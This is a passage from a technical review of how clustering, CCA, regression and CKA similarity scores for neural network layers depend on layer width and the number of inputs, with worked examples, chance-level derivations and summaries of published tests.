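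That may be true, but the silhouette scores are weak evidence for it. If each score is computed from distances at its own embedding size, as is usual, dropping noisy coordinates raises the score even when every document stays in the same cluster. Scoring both clusterings in the same space would remove this ambiguity. The study's search results are better evidence. On one dataset, the system answered 60.5% of questions exactly with shortened embeddings and 59.3% with full ones.

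### The generalized discrimination value

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, designed the GDV to compare class separation between layers of different widths. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Z-score each coordinate: subtract its mean over all inputs and divide by its standard deviation.
2. Halve the results.
3. Take the mean distance within each class, averaged over classes, and subtract the mean distance between classes, averaged over pairs of classes.
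4. Divide by √d.

A more negative GDV means better separation. The GDV is about 0 for shuffled labels and −1 for two equally large classes that have each shrunk to a point, if the two points differ in every coordinate. Schilling and colleagues illustrate the scale with two clusters in a plane, centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The GDV is −0.72 when the clusters have a standard deviation of 0.2 in each coordinate, and −0.14 when the standard deviation is 1 and the clusters overlap.

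They then measured the GDV at each layer of image classifiers with 15 hidden layers. On handwritten digits (MNIST), it fell quickly over the first five layers to about −0.4 and then levelled off. On pictures of clothing, it stayed flat or rose for two layers before falling to about −0.3. On CIFAR-10, small photographs of objects and animals, it stayed flat or rose for five layers and then fell to only about −0.1. CIFAR-10 networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers all followed the same curve, so a given layer separated the classes about equally well however many layers came after it.

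#### Is it independent of width?

Schilling and colleagues tested this claim by turning each point (x, y) into (x, y, y), and by embedding the data in still more dimensions. The GDV did not change. But (x, y, y) only repeats a coordinate that was already there. The following values apply their formula to other ways of widening the same data. They are a calculation for the clusters with standard deviation 0.2 and many inputs, not results from their paper:

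| Change to the two coordinates | Width | GDV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −0.71 |
| Each copied 500 times | 1,000 | −0.71 |
| Randomly rotated into 1,000 coordinates | 1,000 | about −0.6 |
| 8 coordinates of pure noise added | 10 | −0.13 |
| 98 coordinates of pure noise added | 100 | −0.012 |
| 998 coordinates of pure noise added | 1,000 | −0.0012 |

The best possible accuracy is above 99.9% in every row. Copying each coordinate 500 times multiplies all distances by √500, and the GDV's division by √d cancels this exactly. Copying doesn't affect the silhouette even without this division, because the silhouette is already a ratio of distances. Noise coordinates make all distances longer, so the difference between the two mean distances shrinks roughly as 1/√d. Dividing by √d shrinks it again, so the GDV falls as 1/d, like the silhouette.

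Because the GDV z-scores each coordinate, it also depends on whether a network stores a distinction in one unit or in many. In the earlier example with means 6 apart, the GDV at width 100 is −0.006 if a single coordinate carries the class difference, and about −0.05 after a random rotation spreads the difference over all coordinates. The rotation changes no distance between inputs, so the silhouette and the best possible accuracy stay the same.

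In their supplement, Schilling and colleagues applied random linear maps to 10,000 artificial datasets. The GDV shifted by up to about 0.1 in either direction, while its average was only −0.115. Maps that also doubled the number of coordinates gave the same distribution of shifts. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless describes the GDV as invariant to scaling and transformation. The largest shifts exceed the size of the strongest value in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), which is −0.072 at layer 4 of the language model BERT. The study takes this layer to be where four types of sentence are easiest to separate with a linear rule. BERT's layers all have the same width, but the GDV can also change when the noise or the orientation of the class difference changes,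 so a linear classifier is a more direct test.

The original study includes one test on trained networks of different shapes. One network had 256 units in every hidden layer, the other narrowed from 256 to 116, and their GDV curves were almost identical. But the widths differ by little more than a factor of two, and the test doesn't show what would happen if the extra units carried only noise.

Some of the same researchers later ran the missing test in *Extracting continuous sleep depth from EEG data without machine learning* (Metzner, Schilling and colleagues, 2023). They generated two classes with ten independent coordinates, of which only the first five separated the classes. The GDV improved as they added the first five, then worsened strongly as they added the rest. The formula gives about −0.12 for one coordinate, −0.14 for five and −0.07 for all ten. The researchers recommend removing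 all coordinates that do not separate the classes before measuring.

Their sleep recordings show the same effect in real data. They described each of about 70,000 half-minute stretches of brain activity by the strength of 1,050 frequencies and asked how well these separated five sleep stages. Keeping only the first five principal components improved the GDV from −0.018 to −0.047, and keeping one well-chosen component improved it to −0.122. That component is calculated from the 1,050 frequencies, so it cannot contain more information about the sleep stages than they do.

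### Ratios of variance

Other scores divide the separation of the class means by the spread within classes. Whether such a score depends on width is decided by which directions count towards the spread. For the two classes with means 6 apart, and with unlimited inputs, the values are:

| Score | Width 2 | Width 100 | Width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between means / total within-class spread | 4.2 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
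| Between-class variance / total within-class variance | 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Neural-collapse ratio (lower is better) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Fisher's criterion | 36 | 36 | 36 |

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) uses the first score to trace how concepts form across the layers of transformers. Total within-class spread is the square root of the variance summed over all directions, which is √d here. The paper warns that two layers with equal scores can differ in how well a classifier could separate their classes, because a few directions with very large variance may dominate the sum. The table shows that equally separable classes can also have very different scores.

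The second score is 9/d because each class mean is a distance of 3 from the common centre. This equals Δ²/(4d), so in a wide layer the silhouette is approximately a ratio of total variances.

The neural-collapse ratio behaves differently. Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, is the tendency of a classifier's last hidden layer to map all training inputs of a class to nearly the same point late in training. A common measure of it is

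trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / K

Here Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, and K is the number of classes. The pseudoinverse is zero in every direction in which the class means do not differ, so noise in those directions does not affect the score. In the example, the class means differ in only one direction. The within-class variance along it is 1 and the variance of the means is 9, so the score is (1/9)/2 = 0.056 at any width.

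This advantage shrinks when there are few inputs per class. The sampling errors of the class means add about 4d/n to the squared gap between two equally large classes. With 100 inputs at width 4,096, they add 164 to a true squared gap of 36, and the score falls from 0.056 to about 0.01. Two classes that do not differ would score 0.012 and so look more collapsed than the well-separated classes do with unlimited inputs. A comparison between widths therefore needs many inputs per class or a correction for this error.

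Fisher's criterion compares the gap between class means with the within-class variance in each direction. For normal classes with equal covariance, it determines the best possible accuracy, so it reflects class separation more faithfully than any other score in the table. But calculating it requires inverting the within-class covariance matrix, which is impossible when d is larger than n.

### Comparing clusters with labels

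One can also run a clustering algorithm on a layer and check whether the resulting clusters match known labels. The Rand index is the share of input pairs on which the two groupings agree, meaning that both put the pair together or both keep it apart. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects this for chance:

ARI = (Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index)

The expected value in the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is the average Rand index over random reassignments that keep all group sizes fixed. ARI is 1 for a perfect match and 0 on average for unrelated groupings. If two classes are equally large and the clusters place a share p of each class correctly, ARI is (2p − 1)², so 90% correct gives 0.64.

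Mutual-information scores instead measure how much knowing an input's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. The normalized version, also called the V-measure, divides this reduction by the average of the cluster and label uncertainties. Its chance level is above zero and depends on the numbers of inputs, clusters and labels. For 1,000 inputs, the chance level is about 0.02 with ten clusters and ten labels, and about 0.06 with twenty of each. Adjusted mutual information subtracts this chance level.

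These chance levels do not depend on width, because their formulas use only group memberships. But the algorithm that produces the clusters still works on concentrated distances. The most common one, k-means, repeatedly assigns each input to the nearest cluster centre, then moves each centre to the mean of its members. Because an input is included in the mean of its own cluster, that centre is closer to it by about 4d/n in squared distance when there are two equal clusters. In the example, the correct centre is otherwise closer by about 36. If d is more than nine times n, an input in the wrong cluster will typically stay there, even if all the others are in the right place.

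Splitting the inputs along the strongest principal direction avoids this trap. A standard result about large random matrices gives the approximate ARI for the example:

| Width | Silhouette of the true classes | ARI, 1,000 inputs | ARI, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 4,096 | 0.002 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

With 1,000 inputs, the ARI hardly changes while the silhouette falls by a factor of 40. With 100 inputs, the wide layer's ARI is much lower even though its classes are just as separable. Random clustering has an expected ARI of zero at every width, but when inputs are few, the highest ARI an algorithm can reach depends on d/n, the ratio of width to number of inputs.

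Tests on text embeddings suggest that width itself often has little effect on such scores. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) clustered Reddit and Stack Exchange posts and arXiv papers, and used V-measure to score agreement with the known topics. They then repeated the test with only the first coordinates of each embedding. Cutting gte-Qwen2 from 3,584 to 128 coordinates lowered its score by about 0.8 points out of 100, while cutting E5-large from 1,024 to 128 lowered its score by about 13. Keeping randomly chosen coordinates gave similar results.

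The difference is consistent with the number of directions each model uses. Tsukagoshi and Sasano used the distances from each text to its two nearest neighbours to estimate each model's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. The estimate was about 11 for gte-Qwen2 with a clustering prompt, and 38 to 42 for E5-large. *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025) likewise reports that shortening the model's matryoshka embeddings lowers clustering scores only slightly, while tasks such as ranking search results need more coordinates.

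Tsukagoshi and Sasano also compared models after cutting them to the same width. The larger, better-performing models stayed ahead of the smaller ones, so their advantage does not come only from having more coordinates. Such comparisons should also use the same number of clusters, because some label-based scores systematically rise or fall with that number, as Simpson and colleagues warn.

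## CCA and regression scores when width approaches the number of inputs

Unlike clustering scores, scores based on CCA or linear regression partly or completely ignore whether a layer stretches some of its directions and shrinks others, because they measure how well linear combinations of one layer's activations match those of another. They can be used to compare layers of any two widths, but they need many more inputs than coordinates, because with too few inputs two unrelated layers can look almost identical.

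### How the scores work

Each coordinate of a layer is a list of n activations, one per input. Subtract the mean from each list, and the linear combinations of these lists form a subspace. CCA compares the subspaces of two layers:

1. Find the combination of the first layer's coordinates and the combination of the second layer's coordinates that correlate most strongly across inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁.
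2. Find the next most correlated pair among the combinations that are uncorrelated with those already chosen.
3. Continue until the narrower layer has no directions left.

For layers of widths d₁ and d₂, with d₁ no larger than d₂, CCA gives d₁ canonical correlations between 0 and 1. They are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, as Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024) explain in their survey *Canonical Correlation Analysis*. Researchers usually report the mean of the correlations or their mean square, (ρ₁² + … + ρ_d₁²)/d₁.

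In the earlier example with two cats and two trucks, the coordinates of layer A are (2, 2, −2, −2) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Layer B has two coordinates that each equal the first list divided by 2, and a third that copies the second list. The two layers span the same subspace, so both canonical correlations are 1.

Regression gives a similar score, R². It predicts every coordinate of layer X from all coordinates of layer Y by least squares, and R² is the share of X's total variance that the predictions explain. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues show that CCA's mean squared canonical correlation equals the R² obtained after making X's directions uncorrelated and giving them equal variance. Regression therefore gives more weight to X's high-variance directions, while CCA treats all directions equally.

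### Should a score ignore linear changes?

CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation of either layer, that is, any mixing or stretching of coordinates that another matrix can undo. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) valued this property in *SVCCA* because it lets researchers compare layers whose coordinates have no natural correspondence.

The argument for invariance to invertible linear transformations is based on the next layer, which multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W. If X becomes XA and W becomes A⁻¹W, the product is still XW, and the network's output does not change. The difference between X and XA then seems to be only a choice of coordinates.

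Kornblith and colleagues reply that training does not treat X and XA alike. In linear models, gradient descent learns first along the input directions with the most variance. If training stops early, or if many settings of the weights fit the data, the solution depends on the scale of the inputs. Scale also carries information. Networks trained from different random starting weights have similar leading principal directions, and distances between activation vectors, which depend mostly on those directions, are useful for tasks such as transferring one picture's style to another. CCA gives two networks that match only in their strongest directions the same score as two that match only in their weakest.

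Both arguments are sound, but they concern different questions. Ignoring linear changes makes sense for studying what a later layer could read out with suitable weights, and less sense for studying distances or the course of training.

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when a layer has a large condition number, the ratio between the scales of its strongest and weakest directions. Because CCA ignores scale, a direction with a millionth of the strongest direction's variance counts just as much, so tiny amounts of noise can change the score.

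### Every sufficiently wide layer gets the same score

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score with this invariance stops distinguishing between layers once their width reaches the number of inputs. Let X and Y be two layers of the same width d, with d at least n, and suppose that the n activation vectors of each are linearly independent. Then both layers have the same similarity to any third layer Z. The proof takes four steps:

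1. X has n independent rows and d columns. If d is larger than n, add d − n further rows so that all d rows are independent. Call this square matrix X′, and build Y′ from Y in the same way.
2. X′ and Y′ are invertible, so A = X′⁻¹Y′ is an invertible matrix.
3. Multiplying gives X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation read XA = Y.
4. The score ignores invertible linear changes, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

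X could be a trained layer and Y pure noise. The proof requires invariance to linear changes in only one argument, so it also covers regression, where linear changes to the predicting layer don't affect R².

With enough width, CCA and regression scores reach 1 whatever the layers represent. After centring, n inputs leave a space of n − 1 dimensions, so a layer with n − 1 independent coordinates spans the whole space, including the subspace of any other layer. Only one of the two layers has to be this wide. In the four-picture example, a layer that assigns three random numbers to each picture would almost certainly have a perfect CCA score with layer A. *High-Dimension, Low Sample Size Asymptotics of Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2016) describes the same problem in statistics, where infinitely many pairs of directions have a correlation of 1 when n is smaller than the larger width.

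Collecting more inputs is not always practical. Some convolutional networks have layers with more activations than there are examples in the training set.

### The chance level rises long before that

Take two unrelated layers that are both narrower than n − 1. Scale one direction of the narrower layer to length 1 and shuffle the inputs. Averaged over shuffles, the direction's squared length is spread evenly over the n − 1 available dimensions, so the share d₂/(n−1) falls inside the wider layer's subspace. The squared canonical correlations add up to the total of these shares over d₁ perpendicular directions. Dividing by d₁ gives

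expected mean squared correlation = d₂/(n−1)

The narrower width cancels out of the chance level, which depends only on the wider layer's width and the number of inputs. If the wider layer has width 768 and there are 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 768/1,023, or about 0.75. The spectrum, and therefore the effective dimension, does not change this value as long as no coordinate is a linear combination of the others.

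The plain mean of the correlations has an even higher chance level. The values in the last column below are approximations for two layers of equal width with independent Gaussian activations:

| Width of both layers | Inputs | Chance level, mean squared correlation | Chance level, mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 768 | 1,024 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 768 | 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
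| 4,096 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

In the second row, two 768-dimensional subspaces lie in a 1,023-dimensional space. They must share at least 513 dimensions, so at least 513 of the 768 canonical correlations are exactly 1.

The chance level of regression R² is also width divided by n − 1, but only the width of the predicting layer matters. With 1,024 inputs, a layer of width 768 explains 75% of the variance of an unrelated layer of width 64, while the narrow layer explains 6% of the wide layer's variance. A researcher could easily mistake this asymmetry for evidence that the wide layer contains the narrow layer's information.

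For convolutional layers, the ratio also depends on how the activations are arranged. Raghu and colleagues treat each image position as a separate input when they compare the same layer in two networks, but as separate coordinates when they compare different layers. With 10,000 images and 64 channels on an 8-by-8 grid, the first arrangement gives a width of 64 and 640,000 inputs, for a chance level of about 0.0001. The second gives a width of 4,096 and 10,000 inputs, for a chance level of about 0.41. The first figure is somewhat too low for real images, because neighbouring positions are correlated and so are not independent inputs.

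### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

Raghu and colleagues found that many directions in a layer contribute little. In one layer of 512 units, the 25 directions that CCA matched best between two networks gave nearly the same classification accuracy as the whole layer. Their score, SVCCA, therefore keeps only the strongest principal directions of each layer, enough to hold 99% of the variance, and then averages the canonical correlations between the two layers' remaining directions.

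Keeping only the top principal directions of each layer before CCA lowers the chance level of the mean squared correlation to m/(n−1), where n is the number of inputs and m is the larger of the two numbers of retained directions. But m depends on how quickly the variance falls across directions. For example, two layers could both be 768 wide, with the variance of the i-th principal direction falling as 1/i² in the first and as 1/i in the second. Keeping enough directions to explain 99% of the variance retains 56 in the first layer and 715 in the second. With 1,024 inputs, the average score against an unrelated layer with the same spectrum is then 0.05 for the first and 0.70 for the second. Lowering the threshold to 95% retains 12 and 536 directions, so the chance levels still differ widely.

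The number of directions kept also depends on the exact threshold rule. *SVCCA* describes the threshold in its main text as a share of variance, but the formula in its appendix sums singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Under that formula, the first layer would also keep 715 directions.

SVCCA can keep many directions even when the effective dimension is low. In the earlier example of a 4,096-wide layer where one direction holds 90% of the variance, the effective dimension is 1.23, but the 99% rule keeps 3,687 directions because the rest of the variance is spread evenly across the others.

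No threshold for how many principal directions to keep is safe in general. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) proves that keeping more directions can raise the estimated canonical correlations but never lower them. In one of its simulations, two datasets shared three signals with correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and each also contained two stronger signals of its own. Keeping more than five directions led to overestimates of all three correlations. Keeping fewer than five risks losing shared signals, because the stronger private signals come first.

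SVCCA can also overstate similarity because it divides by the smaller number of directions. Raghu and colleagues describe a layer with 50 directions and another with 200, of which 50 match the first layer and 150 carry other useful information. The average correlation over the smaller layer is 1, although three quarters of the larger layer has no counterpart. Discarding weak directions doesn't change this if the other 150 are strong. Dividing the sum of the correlations by √(d₁d₂) instead of d₁ would give 0.5.

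Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos, Raghu and Bengio's *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), keeps all canonical directions but weights each by the sum of its absolute inner products with the layer's coordinates. Directions that account for more of the layer's activity therefore get more weight. They tested this on artificial layers with 200 coordinates and 2,000 inputs, where some directions carried a shared signal and the rest carried weaker, unrelated noise. As the share of noise directions grew, the unweighted mean fell sharply, while the weighted mean stayed largely stable.

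PWCCA's weights do not help when n is small, because once a layer has n − 1 independent coordinates, all canonical correlations are 1, and so is any weighted average of them. Kornblith and colleagues also show that squaring the correlations and the inner products makes PWCCA identical to regression R². PWCCA therefore depends on width much as regression does. Like regression, it is also asymmetric, since the result depends on which layer supplies the weights.

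Morcos and colleagues trained groups of image classifiers whose last convolutional layer had between 128 and 3,584 channels, and found that larger networks were more similar to each other. To keep width equal across comparisons, they used a random subset of 128 channels from that layer each time. They expected this to make the larger networks look less similar, if anything, because it discards more of their channels. Differences in chance scores between wide and narrow layers therefore cannot explain their result.

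### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test for similarity scores. The test compares several trained networks that differ only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the layer of another that scores as most similar should be the one at the same depth.

They ran the test on ten small convolutional networks with ten layers each, trained on CIFAR-10. Excluding the output layer leaves nine candidates, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. They also tested the encoders of ten transformers trained to translate English into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers of equal width, and the researchers measured activations at four points in each sublayer.

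| Score | Convolutional networks, correct matches | Transformers, correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85–95% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 88–95% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 76–90% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 85–91% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87–96% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 37–84% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 74–96% |

On the convolutional networks, most of the CCA scores do no better than guessing, and the mean correlation does much worse, so it must systematically rank wrong layers above the right one. Differences in width probably explain this. The first two layers have 16 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, or 16,384 coordinates if flattened. With the 50,000 training images, the chance level of the mean squared correlation is then 0.33 for any comparison that involves one of these layers, but only 0.05 for two late layers with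 2,304 coordinates each. A late layer can therefore score as more similar to an early layer than to its true counterpart.

The transformer results fit this explanation, since all sublayers have the same width and therefore the same chance level for CCA, but they do not prove it, because the ratio of width to inputs was also much lower. With 75,804 tokens as inputs, even a width of 1,024 would give a chance level of only 0.014.

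The test is strong evidence against using CCA to compare wide layers of different sizes with too few inputs, but it doesn't show that CKA is better in general. The 99.3% result comes from one small architecture, and on the transformers CCA did about as well as CKA. The test also measures only whether a score matches layers correctly, and a score can do that while missing differences that affect what a network does.

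### Scores compared with network behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, therefore compared scores with measurable behaviour. They took a set of representations, chose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference, and checked whether representations further from it also differed more in accuracy. Besides CKA and PWCCA, they tested the Procrustes distance, which is the distance left between two sets of points after rotating one onto the other as closely as possible. For BERT, the rank correlations between distance and accuracy difference were:

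| What varied, and the measure of behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and random seed; probe for question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Layer and random seed; probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted principal directions and seed; probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed; accuracy on unusual sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

CKA ranks first when the layer varies but last in the other two comparisons. The deletions show why. Ding and colleagues removed principal directions from BERT's last layer, weakest first, until the distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between models trained with different random seeds. For PWCCA, this took about 55% of the directions, and the accuracy of a sentiment probe fell from 80% to 75%. For CKA, it took 97%, and accuracy fell to 63%.

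PWCCA has the opposite weakness. By this measure, the seventh layer of one BERT model was further from the seventh layer of another with a different seed than from any other layer of its own model. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization adds noise mainly in unimportant directions, which CCA counts too heavily.

These results weaken the case for CKA as a general-purpose score, but they provide little evidence about comparisons across widths. All BERT layers in these tests had the same width, except where deletions narrowed the representation. The image classifiers did vary in width, but PWCCA could not be computed for them because their layers had more coordinates than there were inputs.

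Two networks can also score as highly similar without doing the same thing. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained thousands of recurrent networks with 64 to 256 units. On one task, SVCCA similarity was higher between trained and untrained networks with the same activation function than between trained networks with different activation functions, even though only the trained networks could solve the task.

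The *ReSi* benchmark extends this kind of evaluation to 24 scores and six tests. The tests include whether a score can tell networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones, and whether similarity falls with the distance between layers. Klabunde and colleagues found no score that led throughout. By median rank among the 24, the scores discussed here came out as follows:

| Score | Graph networks | Language models | Image models |
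|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 11th | 1st | 8th |
| Linear regression | 14th | 13th | 10th |
| SVCCA | 19th | 8th | 22nd |
| PWCCA | 22nd | 17th | 16th |

Only the test of distance between layers involves different widths, since the others use just the last hidden layer of networks with the same architecture. In BERT, whose layers have equal width, PWCCA ordered pairs of layers almost perfectly by distance, with a rank correlation of 1.00, and CKA reached 0.96. In the image classifier ResNet18, whose layers differ in width, PWCCA reached 0.11, SVCCA 0.20 and regression 0.55, while CKA reached 0.87. This is the same pattern as in the layer-matching test, found by a different research group in a larger network. Again, BERT and ResNet18 differ in more than their widths.

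### Held-out inputs and ridge regression

One remedy is to fit the regression on some inputs and calculate R² on others. A wide layer can then no longer gain from fitting noise. Ridge regression also penalizes large weights, which limits overfitting in the first place. The following values are approximations for 1,024 training inputs and a predicting layer with independent Gaussian coordinates, all equally useful for the prediction:

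| Width of predicting layer | True R² | R² on the training inputs | R² on new inputs | R² on new inputs, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 768 | 0 | 0.75 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 768 | 0.5 | 0.88 | −1.0 | 0.23 |
| 768 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Without a penalty, scoring on new inputs reverses the bias. The wide layer's weights fit so much noise that its predictions are worse than predicting the mean, even when the true R² is 0.5. With the best ridge penalty, unrelated layers score 0 at both widths, but the scores are still on different scales. A true R² of 0.5 appears as 0.47 for the narrow layer and 0.23 for the wide one. This drop in R² is smaller if the useful information lies in a few high-variance directions, which ridge regression shrinks least.

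The ridge penalty affects strong and weak directions differently, so ridge regression is no longer invariant to every linear change and the theorem does not apply to it. Kornblith and colleagues show that a suitably normalized ridge version of CCA connects the scores in this section: it is ordinary CCA with no penalty, regression R² with an extremely large penalty on one layer, and linear CKA with extremely large penalties on both.

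They nevertheless advise against penalties for exploratory work, for three reasons. Choosing the penalties by cross-validation takes a lot of computation, the result depends on the number of inputs, and a penalty that improves prediction makes it less clear what "similarity" means. The table supports the second objection. The third is weaker if the aim is to learn how much of one layer a linear map can predict from another, because R² on new inputs measures that directly for a given training set. To compare widths fairly, one can repeat the calculation with increasing numbers of training inputs and check whether the scores level off. In the example without a penalty, a layer of width 768 with a true R² of 0.5 would score about 0.49 on new inputs after training on 50,000.

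## CKA: what it weights, its chance level and its corrected estimators

CCA and regression scores rise with width because they count every direction in full, however little a layer varies along it. CKA weights directions by their variance, so it remains usable when a layer has more units than there are inputs, and its chance level depends on effective dimension instead of width.

### The formula

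Subtract each coordinate's mean in both layers, and call the two Gram matrices K and L. CKA treats each matrix as a list of n² numbers and takes the cosine between the lists:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs i and j, including each input paired with itself. Many papers write CKA in terms of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the numerator divided by (n − 1)².

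In the example with two cats and two trucks, both layers are already centred. The numerator is 156 and the squared entries of their Gram matrices sum to 292 and 84, so CKA is 156/√(292 × 84) = 0.996. This is slightly below their CCA score of 1 because the layers divide their variance differently between the two directions they share.

The numerator is also the sum of the squared inner products between every coordinate of one layer and every coordinate of the other, which here is 64 + 64 + 16 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 156. Computing it this way requires a table of only d₁ by d₂ numbers, which is convenient when there are many inputs. It also shows that copying every coordinate of a layer leaves CKA unchanged because the copies multiply the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

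Statisticians have used linear CKA since 1976 under the name RV coefficient, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* notes.

### Weighting by variance

Let λ_i be the variance along the first layer's i-th principal direction, and let u_i be the list of the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1. Let μ_j and v_j be the same for the second layer. Then

CKA = Σ λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / √(Σ λ_i² × Σ μ_j²)

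The mean squared correlation from CCA is the sum of the same squared inner products (u_i · v_j)², equally weighted and divided by the smaller width. CKA is thus CCA weighted by variance. If one direction has ten times the variance of another in both layers, agreement along it counts a hundred times as much in CKA.

Independently trained networks can share only a few strong directions. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, two CIFAR-10 classifiers shared about ten in their 64-unit last hidden layers, the same as the number of classes.

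Neuroscientists often compare two systems by representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each system, they compute the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli, and then they compare the two tables of distances. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that RSA is identical to linear CKA when it uses squared Euclidean distances, centres both tables and takes the cosine between them. The squared distance between inputs i and j is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. Centring removes the first two terms, because each is constant along a row or a column, and the factor −2 cancels in the cosine.

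Many RSA studies skip the centring, which raises the lowest possible score. For three stimuli represented in a plane, Williams finds that the uncentred score cannot fall below 1/3, even when CKA is 0. Versions of RSA that use rank correlations are not equivalent to CKA.

### The chance level

The chance level of CKA follows from averaging over all shuffles of the second layer's inputs:

1. A shuffle moves the entries of L around without changing them, so the denominator stays the same.
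2. Each diagonal entry of K meets, on average, the mean diagonal entry of L. If the diagonals sum to T₁ and T₂, these products add up to T₁T₂/n.
3. After centring, all entries of a matrix sum to zero, so the off-diagonal entries sum to −T₁ and −T₂. Their products add up to T₁T₂/(n(n − 1)) on average.
4. The two parts together make T₁T₂/(n − 1). The ratio T₁²/Σ K_ij² is the first layer's effective dimension on these n inputs, D₁, and the same holds for D₂. Dividing by the denominator therefore gives

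chance level = √(D₁D₂) / (n − 1)

Shi and colleagues state this result, which statisticians already knew for the RV coefficient. It is exact for any two layers, provided that D₁ and D₂ come from the same n inputs as the score. For a layer with equal variance in all d directions, the effective dimension measured on n inputs is about nd/(n + d), so two such layers have a chance level of about d/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs:

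| Two unrelated layers | Effective dimension on these inputs | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Both 768 wide, equal variances | 439 | 0.43 |
| Both 4,096 wide, equal variances | 819 | 0.80 |
| Any widths, effective dimension 20 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Both 4,096 wide, 90% of variance in one direction | 1.2 | 0.001 |
| One from the second row, one from the third | 819 and 20 | 0.12 |

CKA's chance level, unlike CCA's, is low when a few directions dominate, as they do in many trained networks. But changes in CKA across a transformer's layers may partly reflect changes in effective dimension. Keeping the chance level below 0.01 requires the number of inputs to be about 100 times the effective dimension.

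### Removing self-comparisons

Nearly all of the chance level comes from the second step of the derivation, where each input is compared with itself. With 1,024 inputs, these diagonal terms contribute 99.9% of the average numerator.

Debiased CKA leaves these self-comparisons out. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give the procedure, which rests on an estimator of HSIC by Song and colleagues:

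1. Set the diagonal of both Gram matrices to zero.
2. Let r_i be the sum of row i and t the sum of all entries. Replace every off-diagonal entry K_ij by K_ij − (r_i + r_j)/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)), and leave the diagonal at zero.
3. Take the cosine between the two resulting matrices.

The second step replaces ordinary centring, which would put non-zero values back on the diagonal.

Debiased CKA averages exactly 0 over shuffles for every pair of layers. Shi and colleagues also give its mean square over shuffles, which is 2/(n(n − 3)) for n inputs. With 1,024 inputs, a typical shuffled score therefore lies about 0.0014 from zero, regardless of width or spectrum. The score can be slightly negative.

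Debiasing also corrects the scores of related layers. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.5 and eight times as many coordinates as inputs, it lowers the score from about 0.92 to about 0.25, the true value.

### Random matrices and brain recordings

Murphy and colleagues first tested the correction on random numbers. They compared a fixed matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 coordinates with others that had as many inputs and 10 to 250,000 coordinates. Ordinary CKA rose with width, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. The chance formula gives about 0.07 for 10 coordinates, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.71 for 250,000. The chance value approaches 1 only if both matrices are much wider than the number of inputs.

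They then compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with recordings from people looking at photographs of objects. The functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data came from three people and 720 images and covered twelve brain regions of 60 to 1,104 voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. 39 sensors at the back of the head recorded the magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which came from three people and 1,854 images. As controls, they shuffled the images in the brain data or replaced the data with random numbers.

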